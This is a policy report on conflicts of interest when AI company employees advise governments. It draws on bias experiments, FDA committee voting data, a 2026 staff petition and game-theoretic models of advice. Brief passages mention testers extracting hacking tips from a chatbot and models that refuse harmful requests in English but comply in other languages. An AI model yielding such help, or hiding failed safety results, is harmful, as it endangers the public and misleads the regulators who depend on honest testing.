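# Conflicts of interest in AI companies' advice to governments, and whether rival AI companies can audit each other

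## What a conflict of interest is, and why governments turn to AI companies for advice

Governments have begun to regulate advanced artificial intelligence and need help from people who understand it. Most of those people work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. When one of them advises a government, the resulting decision can raise or lower the value of their employer. This is a conflict of interest, which law, medicine and accounting have long had rules for. In AI, the problem also takes a second form, because some people want rival companies to inspect each other's models.

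Suppose an official has to decide whether a developer may release a new model, and the developer reports that the model gives no useful help to someone building a biological weapon. To check this, the official needs someone who knows how to get a model to show its full capabilities and how far to trust a test that found nothing. Nearly everyone who has done this work on the largest models did it at the developer or at a competitor. The developer's staff gain if the official approves the release, while a competitor's staff may gain from a delay, or from a lenient precedent if they expect to face the same test soon.

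### Why the expertise sits inside companies

Company staff see the models first, and sometimes almost nobody else sees them. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in the world's computer networks. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the British lab was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing. Officials in other countries had to rely on what Anthropic and the testers chose to publish.

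Access to computing power is just as lopsided. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share prospectus, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tested Mythos, lists priority access to a little over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The first figure covers one company's future purchases and the second a share in a national programme, but no adjustment for that difference would bring them close.

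The institute also pays much less than AI companies do. Most of its offers are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to a job advertisement reposted by Jobs Radar. The New York Times reported that many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there, and that some of them call it a "tour of duty", which suggests that they do not expect to stay. The institute has roughly 100 technical staff, while Anthropic alone had about 5,000 employees in June 2026, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026), though many of them do no research. Britain still spends more than America, with a budget of £66 million a year for the institute, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

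AI developers decide how much to tell governments about their methods, and their secrecy keeps knowledge inside the companies. The New York Times reported that the AI Security Institute's researchers do not learn how companies train their best models, but the institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both may be true if developers outline their methods but withhold the details.

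Outsiders can still find problems in AI models. The institute has found serious gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, and in the spring of 2026 its testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. But it built that expertise largely by hiring from the industry. Its chief technology officer used to lead a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. This movement of people between government posts and the companies those posts affect is called the revolving door, and here it is a main source of the government's expertise.

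The same pattern appears in other fields, where the scientists governments want as advisers are often the ones the regulated industry wants too. McComas, Tuite and Sherman (2005) call this the "shared pool" dilemma in *Conflicted scientists*. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, treats it as a reason to write fewer rules for particular technologies and rely on general law, such as liability for harm. That would reduce the need for expert advice but not end it, because a court deciding whether a developer was careless would still want to hear from someone who knows how careful developers behave.

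### What counts as a conflict of interest

The most widely used account comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2009) defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that people reasonably believe to carry a substantial risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose of the job. For a doctor it is the patient's welfare, and for someone advising on the release of an AI model it is the public's safety and benefit. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most are legitimate, and they become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Rules concentrate on money because officials can count it, though Thompson does not think it corrupts more than other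 secondary interests.

In *Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"*, the philosopher describes two ways a professional can fail the person who relies on their judgement. The first is incompetence. The second is a lack of independence, where pressures or loyalties make someone who is able to do the job less likely to do it as a competent colleague would. A conflict of interest is a failure of the second kind, and it does harm because the person who asked for the judgement can no longer rely on it as they normally would.

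Scholars still disagree about how to define a conflict of interest. Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, holds that the term had a clear and agreed meaning in law and public policy long before Thompson's version, while Schwab (2019), in *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment*, finds that it still lacks a clear definition. Thompson and Davis disagree about appearances. Davis treats the appearance of wrongdoing as a separate harm that more information could dispel. Thompson wants to drop the distinction between real and apparent conflicts, because outsiders can never inspect motives and so every conflict depends on how the circumstances look to a reasonable and informed person. Thompson's version arguably suits AI policy better, since hardly anyone outside an AI developer can check what motivated its staff.

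Conflicts also vary in severity, which Thompson judges by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it would do. Influence is more likely when the secondary interest is large relative to normal pay in the field, when the tie is long and close, and when the job allows much discretion. Harm is worse when the consequences spread widely and nobody independent can review the decision. An engineer who holds shares in a frontier developer and advises on whether to release a model has a serious conflict by nearly all of these criteria. Based on valuations in The New York Times, Anthropic could soon be worth over two hundred times its value at the start of 2023. The institute's chair, an early backer, sold his stake after joining.

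Even so, Thompson allows that a serious conflict is sometimes worth accepting. His example is a scientist who discovered a treatment, holds the patent, and helps to design its clinical trial because the results might not be valid otherwise. This is the strongest argument for taking advice from AI companies, but it is weaker in AI than in medicine because Thompson relies on reviewers who have no conflict, and governments lack such reviewers for AI.

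### Why honest people have conflicts, and what a conflict is not

In Davis's commentary, a university invites a professor to join a committee that awards research money, although the professor is applying for some of it. The vice-president suggests the usual remedy, recusal, which means standing aside from a decision in which one has an interest. The professor would leave the room only while the committee discusses the professor's own application. Davis finds this inadequate because the professor will still judge the competing applications, and may mark them down without noticing or mark them up by trying too hard to be fair. "Even you cannot know whose interest you will in fact serve," he writes. An engineer from one AI company who evaluates a competitor's model faces the same difficulty.

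Experiments support his view. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that affiliation with an interested party shifted people's judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public ones, so they apparently believed what they said. Charles Wilson went from running General Motors to running the US Defense Department in the 1950s. He told senators that he had long seen no difference between the good of the country and the good of the company (Katie Couric Media, *What are Conflicts of Interest and What Can Be Done About Them?*). He may well have meant it, but he had a conflict of interest either way, because General Motors was a defence contractor.

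Bias is an actual, systematic lean in a judgement. A shareholder who rates a model exactly as a disinterested expert would has a conflict of interest but isn't biased. A tester with no ties to any company is still biased if they always go easy on models that write politely. Corruption is the deliberate sale or abuse of a judgement, as when an evaluator takes a developer's money to leave a failed test out of a report. Partisanship is loyalty to a side. An adviser may oppose licensing because their party does, even if they stand to gain nothing. Two biologists with no stake can also read the same test results and disagree about whether the model would help an amateur.

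The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* distinguishes conflicts of interest from conflicts of obligation, in which two duties each have a legitimate claim to come first. For example, a tester who finds a dangerous flaw while bound by a confidentiality agreement has a duty to the company to keep quiet and perhaps a duty to warn the public. The two kinds of conflict can be confused in practice. An employee who joins a government panel may feel similarly torn between employer and state, but the purpose of the panel's work makes the public's interest primary.

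Conflict-of-interest rules can also be too broad. In the Ash Center's summary of their work, Thompson and his colleague Archon Fung give the example of an education economist whom the rules barred from working on federal student loan policy because she had a student loan, as tens of millions of other Americans do.

### Capture and independence

A person or organisation can have a conflict of interest before anything goes wrong, whereas regulatory capture means that regulation has come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues call something regulatory capture only if industry influence has produced an outcome against the public interest. By that definition, a company could write half of a regulation and it would not count as capture, as long as the result isn't against the public interest. The researchers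 consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable because regulators need the industry's technical knowledge.

Their evidence comes from 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence. In the older theory of capture, established firms seek strict rules that keep newcomers out, but these experts mostly feared weak rules or none. In 15 of the 17 interviews, they named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which questions policymakers take up. An adviser can have this influence without giving a false answer. In *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)*, Goanta, Aletras and colleagues (2023) also count capture by special interest groups, and warn about prominent academics as much as prominent firms, so an official who excludes company staff still has to consider who would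 advise in their place.

Independence is freedom from interests and ties that could distort a judgement about the matter or company in question. Accountants have worked out its requirements in the most detail. *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions* (Davis and Johnston, 2009) describes the American accountants' professional code, which requires auditors to be independent "in fact and appearance" and so bars them from investing in a client or serving as its director. An accountant with a conflict may sometimes provide other services after disclosing the interest to the client and getting consent. Disclosure and consent are not enough for audits, because investors who never met the auditor rely on the result. The code also lists advising a client while holding a significant interest in its major competitor as a situation that should raise concern.

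### Four kinds of help, and two proposals

How much independence a government should insist on depends on what it is asking for.

| | Who acts | What they see | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | An expert, inside or outside a company | What they already know, plus what officials show them | Officials weigh it and decide |
| Evaluation | A tester: the developer, a rival, a government body or an outside group | The model, with whatever access the developer or the law gives | A finding about what the model can do or tends to do |
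| Audit | An auditor | A company's claims, systems or practices, held against a stated standard | A reported conclusion on whether the company meets the standard |
| Information sharing | Whoever holds the information, usually the developer | Nothing new; they pass on what they have | The recipient has to judge what it means |

The British institute mostly carries out evaluations. It has no regulatory power, so a bad result stops a release only if the developer, or someone with legal authority, acts on it. In this report, a rival audit is an audit or safety test by a competitor. Its advocates also call it peer review. A third-party auditor is neither the developer nor a competitor.

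One proposal is that governments take advice on advanced AI from people who work for frontier developers, with safeguards against their conflicts of interest. The other, from Elon Musk, is that rival companies audit each other's models.

Rival audits and advice from AI company employees both depend on someone choosing the right experts. An official who cannot judge a model will also struggle to judge people who claim they can, and may rely on reputation or a company's own recommendation. Both also depend on companies being willing to report on one another. A rival audit protects nobody if the auditor finds a dangerous flaw and keeps quiet, perhaps because its own model has the same flaw and will be audited next. An adviser from one company can help a government understand another company's model only if the adviser can speak freely without being punished by their employer.

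## How a stake in an AI company can bias honest advice

People who distrust advice from AI company staff rarely accuse them of lying. Their argument allows that every adviser is sincere, and it has four premises:

1. Staff at frontier developers have stakes in their employers.
2. Regulation changes the value of those stakes.
3. A stake biases a person's judgement even when the person is sincere.
4. The government that receives the advice cannot easily correct for the bias.

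If all four are true, a government cannot protect itself by screening advisers for honesty, because the honest ones lean too.

### What staff have at stake

Shares are probably the largest stake for many staff. AI developers pay people partly in shares, or in options to buy shares later at a fixed price, and usually hand them over in instalments across several years. Employees who leave or lose their jobs normally forfeit their "unvested" shares, the ones they have not yet received. A recruiting battle in 2025 pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). Few employees earn nearly that much, but those who do are among the people a government would most like to consult.

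Unlike the value of a stake, a salary does not rise and fall with the share price, so an adviser paid only a salary has little to lose from a rule that costs the company some profit. They still have a lot to lose if a rule closes their project or a manager resents their advice.

People can also have a stake in AI companies they hope to work for. A government tester who hopes to join a developer in two years has a reason to stay on good terms with every developer, even without owning shares in any of them.

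Confidentiality and non-disparagement terms restrict what advisers may say, whatever they think. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed an open letter, six of them anonymously. The Hill reported that they said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves, and that they asked companies to give up terms that forbid criticism over risks. An adviser bound by such terms can say only true things and still mislead, because the facts they leave out will mostly be the ones that embarrass the company.

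Loyalty to colleagues and belief in the company's mission are harder to measure than a financial stake, and people can't give them up before taking a government post the way they can sell shares. Someone who joined a developer because they thought it more careful than its competitors may sincerely believe that any rule that slows it down helps a more reckless company. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter on America's drug advisory committees, treats strong prior conviction as a problem separate from money and calls it "intellectual bias".

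### What a rule costs one employee

Suppose a government asks an employee with $2 million in unvested shares about a rule that would probably cut the company's value by 5%. If the rule passes, the employee loses $100,000, roughly a year's salary at the lower end of the range at Britain's AI Security Institute. One adviser seldom decides whether a rule passes, but if a favourable opinion would raise the rule's chances by ten percentage points, giving that opinion costs the employee $10,000 on average.

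The risk of dismissal may matter more. An employee who loses the job loses all $2 million, so even a 1% chance of dismissal costs $20,000 on average, twice the effect through the share price. The risk also pushes employees to advise what their employer wants to hear, which may not be what would raise the share price. The most famous researchers may feel this pressure less than ordinary engineers do, because they are harder to replace. International Business Times reported that some researchers have considerable freedom to criticise their employers' decisions publicly, and that they use it.

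Governments already make decisions large enough to matter to AI companies' shareholders. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with American export controls, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because officials judged that the model had capabilities similar to those that triggered the restrictions on Anthropic. Officials need outside experts to help them make that kind of technical judgement.

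### When strict rules help large companies

The employee in the example could also gain from a rule. Much of the cost of complying with a rule does not grow with the size of the company. If a licence requires tests, security measures and paperwork costing $50 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.25% of its revenue on the licence, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half. If the start-up gives up, the large developer can pick up its customers. If investors expect this and value the large developer 5% higher, the employee gains $100,000 and has a reason to recommend the licence.

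Legislators can remove most of the advantage that licensing gives large developers by exempting smaller ones, defined by revenue or computing power. A licence can also give officials the power to stop a large developer's best product, which the company may fear more than it fears start-ups. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly feared that rules would be too weak.

Large AI developers do not all want the same rules. In July 2026 Anthropic did not sign an open letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It published its own position three days later, as the software developer Simon Willison noted. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that such models could be misused for cyberattacks and biological attacks, and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic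 also stated that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. It sells access to models that nobody can download, so it would probably profit from limits on free alternatives and from an end to distillation. Its warnings may well be correct, but an Anthropic employee who advises a government on open-weight models has a financial reason to favour stricter rules, and a Meta employee might lean the other way.

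Regulation can raise or lower the value of a stake, depending on the rule and the company. An official who assumes that company staff always argue for leniency could therefore correct for their bias in the wrong direction.

### Experiments on sincere bias

Researchers have tested whether people can set an interest aside when they try. Several of the best-known experiments, which Babcock and Loewenstein ran with colleagues and review in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), use a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Each pair of participants received the same case file. One played the injured motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they tried to agree on a settlement. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what a judge would award and earned a small bonus for an accurate guess. Participants playing the motorcyclist still guessed higher than those playing the driver.

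The researchers then changed when people learned which side they were on. Among pairs who knew their roles before they read the file, the two guesses differed by about $18,500 on average, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. Among pairs who learned their roles after reading, the guesses differed by about $7,000, and only 6% failed to settle. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that the bias arises because people who know their side give more weight to the facts that help it. They found the same bias in real pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Employees of an AI company always know their side before they open a test report, so they resemble the participants who knew their roles before reading.

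Professional training does not seem to prevent this. In the 2010 experiments by Moore and colleagues, 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States judged five sets of accounts in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. This difference is modest, and when the auditors gave their own view of the correct figures, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

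Still, these auditors had good reason to be careful. They had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias" and had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. The client was imaginary, and nobody paid them to favour it.

In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues added a bonus for accuracy. They put 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent for each side. The agents first advised their own side, then privately gave the experimenter an estimate of the company's value. They earned the bonus if their estimate was close to the value chosen by a panel of eight accounting and finance professors, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents $9.8 million.

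Some agents received a fixed fee, some a share of their side's gains, and some hoped for future business from their client. The researchers found no significant difference between these groups in how biased their private estimates were. This suggests that working for someone is enough to bias a person, and that an employee who sold all their shares would remain biased while they kept the job. Money could still matter, because the experiment had only 56 agents spread over three pay schemes, and they were playing for a few dollars. It is weak evidence about how $2 million in shares would affect someone.

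Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the process "moral seduction". They use this theory to explain why professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. An AI company employee could go through the same process over several years, with no particular moment when they would notice it.

### How experts with company ties voted on new drugs

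The closest real-world comparison comes from medicine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new drugs in the United States, asks committees of outside experts to vote on them. For *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter collected 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared each vote with the financial ties the member had reported.

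Members tied only to the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review, had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour compared with members who had no ties. The Incidental Economist's *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) puts the chance of a favourable vote at 52% for members overall, 63% for those with ties only to the sponsor, and 84% for those who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor but not for any of its competitors.

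FDA advisory committee members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like members with no ties. Their odds of favouring the sponsor were 1.16 times as high, a difference that could easily be chance. Members who had received speaking or similar fees from both sides were less likely than untied members to vote for the sponsor, according to The Milbank Quarterly's summary of the study, *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014).

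Pham-Kanter gave Relias Media two possible explanations. Experts with many ties may depend less on any one company, or they may have been more expert or more sceptical to begin with. The study cannot show which is right, because the ties were not assigned at random. If the second explanation is right, taking money from a second company would not make an adviser more impartial. She also warned that biased experts might collect extra ties to look impartial. The figure of 1.16 is also consistent with a small bias that the study could not detect.

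The result applies to some AI questions better than others. A vote on a drug usually helps one company and may hurt its competitors, so an expert tied to several companies has interests that partly cancel out. The same would hold for an expert with ties to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google who advises on whether one of them may release a particular model. But a liability law, a licensing requirement or an international slowdown would affect all three companies. If it lowered the value of all three, the expert's losses would add up, so the extra ties would make the conflict of interest worse.

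Other researchers doubt that conflicts of interest change what committees decide. Two earlier studies, one commissioned by the FDA, found no statistically significant link between members' ties and their votes. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes a paper in which Joseph Golek and James Cooper compared committee decisions with what investors had expected. Committees with conflicted members approved 70.0% of drugs, and committees without them approved 69.1%. Those with conflicted members made up most of the sample but produced only 42% of the approvals that surprised the market.

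Gaffney points out gaps in this defence. The study did not check whether the FDA and its committees agreed on individual drugs, or whether approved drugs later turned out to be unsafe. A member can also influence a discussion without changing the vote. Committees whose conflicts favoured the drug approved it 80% of the time, compared with about 68% when the conflicts did not favour it. Such round figures may come from very few committees, however.

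Both sets of findings can be true. On average, about 13% of the members at a meeting had a conflict of interest, or about two people on a committee of fifteen. If ties to the sponsor make each of them eleven percentage points more likely to vote yes, together they add about a fifth of a vote, which will rarely change the result. A government that relies on one or two AI company employees has nobody to outvote them, so the figures for individual members are the better guide to its risk.

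### Why officials cannot simply subtract the bias

If officials knew that an adviser understated risks by half, they could double the adviser's estimates. But they would need to know the size and direction of that person's bias on that question, and the adviser cannot tell them. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, buyers' agents believed that their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million on average, when in fact their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. In a third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their private estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and only 25% were right.

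Doctors misjudge themselves in much the same way. The Incidental Economist cites a study in which only 5% of radiation oncologists thought gifts might affect them, while a third thought gifts would affect other radiation oncologists. In another study, researchers followed doctors to two conferences where companies presented new drugs and paid all expenses. Of those interviewed, 85% said such invitations would not influence their use of the drugs. Their prescriptions for those drugs then nearly tripled, far more than the national increase.

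When an adviser discloses a stake, officials learn that it exists but not how much it has changed the advice. To measure that, they would need something to compare the advice with. The experimenters had a panel of professors with no part in the sale, and Pham-Kanter had fifteen years of recorded votes. Governments have few independent experts on frontier models and no comparable record of AI advice.

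They could begin to keep one. Some bias can also be reduced at the source. When the researchers in the motorcycle experiments asked participants to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating, the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. An official could ask an AI company employee to list the weaknesses of their own position by writing the best case for a rule they oppose. But both sides in the experiment had read the whole file, while an official who has not seen the company's internal results cannot tell whether the employee has listed the real weaknesses or the harmless ones.

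### The July 2026 petition

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand AI company staff asked for help in slowing AI down, which one would not expect if their stakes made them favour their employers' profits. Their petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, noted that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. It warned that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

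akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the signatory list that day. It has 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The best known were Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. The total had passed 1,300 by 4 August, when the congressman Josh Gottheimer announced his support in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition* (2026).

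The petition's signers wanted it to be possible to slow down later, as Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. They did not ask for any particular regulation, or for anyone to slow down at the time. They disagreed about how far to go. One OpenAI employee, Leo Gao, wrote that people must coordinate a slowdown to survive, while his colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), Mowshowitz praises the vague wording because it let people with different views sign. He also quotes a critic, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who accused the signers of playing down the danger of extinction.

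This is evidence against a crude version of the argument, in which staff say whatever raises the share price. An international slowdown could cost shareholders a lot, and the signers asked their government to make one possible. The petition is weaker evidence that staff will contradict their employers, because Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Most signers therefore risked little at work, yet 267 of the first 1,134 withheld their names.

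The petition also fits the companies' interests better than it first appears. A developer that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors, but a slowdown that binds every developer leaves their relative positions roughly unchanged. A company worried about safety would much prefer a collective slowdown, and so might a company that only wants less competitive pressure.

The signers were also a minority. According to figures quoted by Mowshowitz, which use headcounts from LinkedIn, they made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Nobody knows what the rest thought, and some may never have seen the petition. A government that picked its advisers from the signers would get a different picture of the risks from one that picked them from everyone else.

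A smaller letter from February 2026 is a better test of independence. In it, more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI backed the limits that Anthropic, their competitor, had set on military uses of its AI, as Axios reported in *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Google had dropped its own ban on AI for weapons and surveillance a year earlier, so its employees were publicly siding with a rival against company policy. But some signed anonymously, and the Google signers were a small share of the nearly 200,000 people its parent company employed. Some staff will oppose their employer in public, but a government would have to look for them.

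### Former staff, academics and campaigners

Hiring people who have left the industry solves part of the problem. A former employee no longer fears dismissal, but may keep the shares that vested before they left. If half of the $2 million had vested, a rule that cuts the company's value by 5% still costs them $50,000. If the company is private, they may be unable to sell, because its shares have no open market. Non-disparagement terms can also still apply after they leave. Some people leave angry, which biases them against the company.

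Academics often have company ties. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by seventeen researchers, argued that governments should demand strong evidence before committing to far-reaching AI policies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that five of the seventeen had business ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and Together.ai. The article later gained a note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name them.

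Academics without such ties still have careers to protect. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, a critique of how medical panels work, cites a report on researchers who have staked their careers on one theory and are likely to resist evidence that there is nothing to find in their field. A professor who has spent ten years studying a particular danger from AI, or debunking it, is in a similar position.

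Campaigners need donors, who may come from the industry. At an FDA hearing on a drug made by Sprout Pharmaceuticals, many speakers who favored approval had taken money from the company, for example for travel, or represented groups in a coalition that supported the drug, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy*. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) notes that the FDA has paid less attention to such ties than to those of its scientific advisers. A group that warns about AI has a different interest, since it will raise less money if the public stops worrying.

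The officials also have a stake in AI. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to hopes for AI, so anyone with an ordinary pension fund would lose money in a crash. But a 5% fall in the value of one developer would hardly change that pension, while it would cost the employee in the example $100,000. Few people outside the companies have a stake that large or that dependent on a single firm.

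An official can also consult people whose interests conflict, hoping that their biases cancel out. That may work on questions like whether to license frontier models, where an engineer at a large developer, a professor with a start-up and a campaigner probably want different things. It would fail on questions like whether the government should spend more on AI safety research, because all three might hope to receive some of the money.

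## How much a government can learn from an adviser with a stake

Biased advice can still be useful. Economists have worked out how much a decision-maker can learn from an adviser who wants a different decision. It depends mostly on whether the decision-maker can check the adviser's claims and on who else is advising.

### Advice that nobody can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies an adviser who knows something the decision-maker does not. The adviser faces no direct penalty for anything they say. The decision-maker cannot check the advice but knows how far the two parties' interests differ.

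Suppose a government is deciding how much latitude to give AI developers, on a scale from 0 (no release without official approval) to 1 (no restrictions). One point on the scale is the safe degree of latitude. An adviser from an AI company knows which point it is, but the government knows only that every point is equally likely. The government's loss is the square of the distance between the latitude it grants and the safe degree, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The adviser's loss works the same way, except that the adviser wants 0.1 more latitude than is safe.

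If the government believed any number it heard, the adviser would exaggerate. When the safe degree was 0.5, the adviser would say 0.6 and get exactly the rule they wanted. If the government realized this and subtracted 0.1, the adviser would say 0.7 instead. The adviser would exaggerate more after each correction, and the government could soon learn nothing from precise numbers.

The government can still trust vaguer advice. Suppose the adviser says "be strict" when the safe degree is below 0.3 and "be lenient" when it is above. If the government hears "be strict", it knows that the safe degree is between 0 and 0.3 and picks the middle, 0.15. If it hears "be lenient", it picks 0.65. When the safe degree is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both choices, so either message suits them equally. When the safe degree is lower, they prefer 0.15, and when it is higher, they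 prefer 0.65. The adviser therefore has no reason to lie, and the government has no reason to doubt them.

The split has to be at 0.3. If it were at 0.5, the government would choose 0.25 or 0.75. An adviser who knew the safe degree was 0.45 would want 0.55. Because 0.55 is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, the adviser would say "be lenient" when the honest message was "be strict".

Without advice, the government would do best to pick 0.5, and its mean squared error would be 0.083. The two messages cut that to 0.031, so this biased adviser removes more than 60% of the government's loss. A third message would not work. For the adviser to stay honest, each range has to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, which is 0.4 here. Three ranges would need at least 0.4 plus 0.8, and the whole scale is only 1 long. The same calculation gives the results for other biases:

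| Extra latitude the adviser wants | Most messages the government can believe | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

With only one possible message, the adviser conveys nothing, and the government might as well not ask.

In the example, "be strict" is more informative than "be lenient" because it narrows the safe degree to a range of 0.3 rather than 0.7. An official therefore learns more when an adviser argues against their own interest, if the official knows whether the adviser gains from strict or lenient rules. That is harder to judge in AI than it sounds, because a large developer can gain from strict rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

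If the government let the adviser choose the rule, the rule would always be 0.1 too lenient, and the mean squared error would be only 0.01. On these numbers, the government should hand over the decision. But this result depends on the bias staying small, and a company whose employee sets the rules has a strong incentive to pick a more biased employee. Squared loss also treats a rule that is too lenient as no worse than one that is too strict by the same amount, which few people would accept if the danger is a biological weapon.

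The adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model knows the truth and shades it on purpose, but the research on conflicts of interest suggests that most biased experts believe what they say. A sincere adviser does not exaggerate further when the official starts to discount the advice, so an official who knew the size of the bias could subtract it and recover the truth. Officials usually don't know the size, but sincere advice can be useful even when they know little about its bias. If a sincere adviser's error could be anything from 0.3 too low to 0.3 too high, a government that took the advice at face value would have a mean squared error of 0.03, about the same as with an adviser who deliberately shades the truth and whose bias it knows to be exactly 0.1.

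The calculating adviser is worse off too. Their average loss is about 0.041 with the two messages, but would be 0.01 if they could commit to telling the truth and be believed. So even a self-interested adviser may want a way to prove what they know.

### Claims that officials can check

A developer can often withhold a test report but cannot easily forge one, because an official could rerun the test. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sufficiently sceptical listener can get all evidence of this kind from a single interested party.

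Suppose a safety test gives a score from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and every developer wants officials to think its score is high. At first, officials assume that developers who publish nothing have an average score of 3. Developers with a 4 or a 5 then publish, because their scores are above that average. Officials conclude that the silent developers have a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so developers with a 3 publish too. That leaves only 1s and 2s among the silent, so developers with a 2 publish as well. In the end, only developers with a 1 stay silent. Economists call this process unravelling, and officials can start it by treating any missing result as the worst possible one.

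Officials can assume that silence means a 1 only if they know that the developer has a result. Suppose half of all developers never ran the test and cannot prove it. Officials can't tell them apart from developers that scored 1 or 2 and chose not to publish. They would expect a silent developer to score about 2.6 on average, so only developers with a 3 or better publish. A government can prevent this by requiring every developer to run the test, even if it leaves publication voluntary.

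Milgrom and Roberts likewise find that scepticism is enough when the decision-maker understands the relevant facts and the interested party's motives. Much of the difficulty is knowing what to ask for. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008), a furnace salesman shows a customer a chart on which one model costs less to own over its lifetime. The chart may be accurate, but a customer who doesn't know how else furnaces differ will not know what the salesman has left out. Similarly, a developer could publish a true result showing that its model refuses dangerous requests in English and omit one showing that it complies in other languages. An official who had never thought of testing other languages would not notice the omission.

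Governments cannot check many of AI companies' claims in this way. Officials can inspect the transcripts of a biological weapons test, the instructions testers gave the model and the time they spent, but they cannot check a prediction that a licensing law would send researchers abroad, or that a model will remain safe after developers connect it to new tools. Even when such predictions sound technical, they fall under Crawford and Sobel's model.

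### When a second adviser helps

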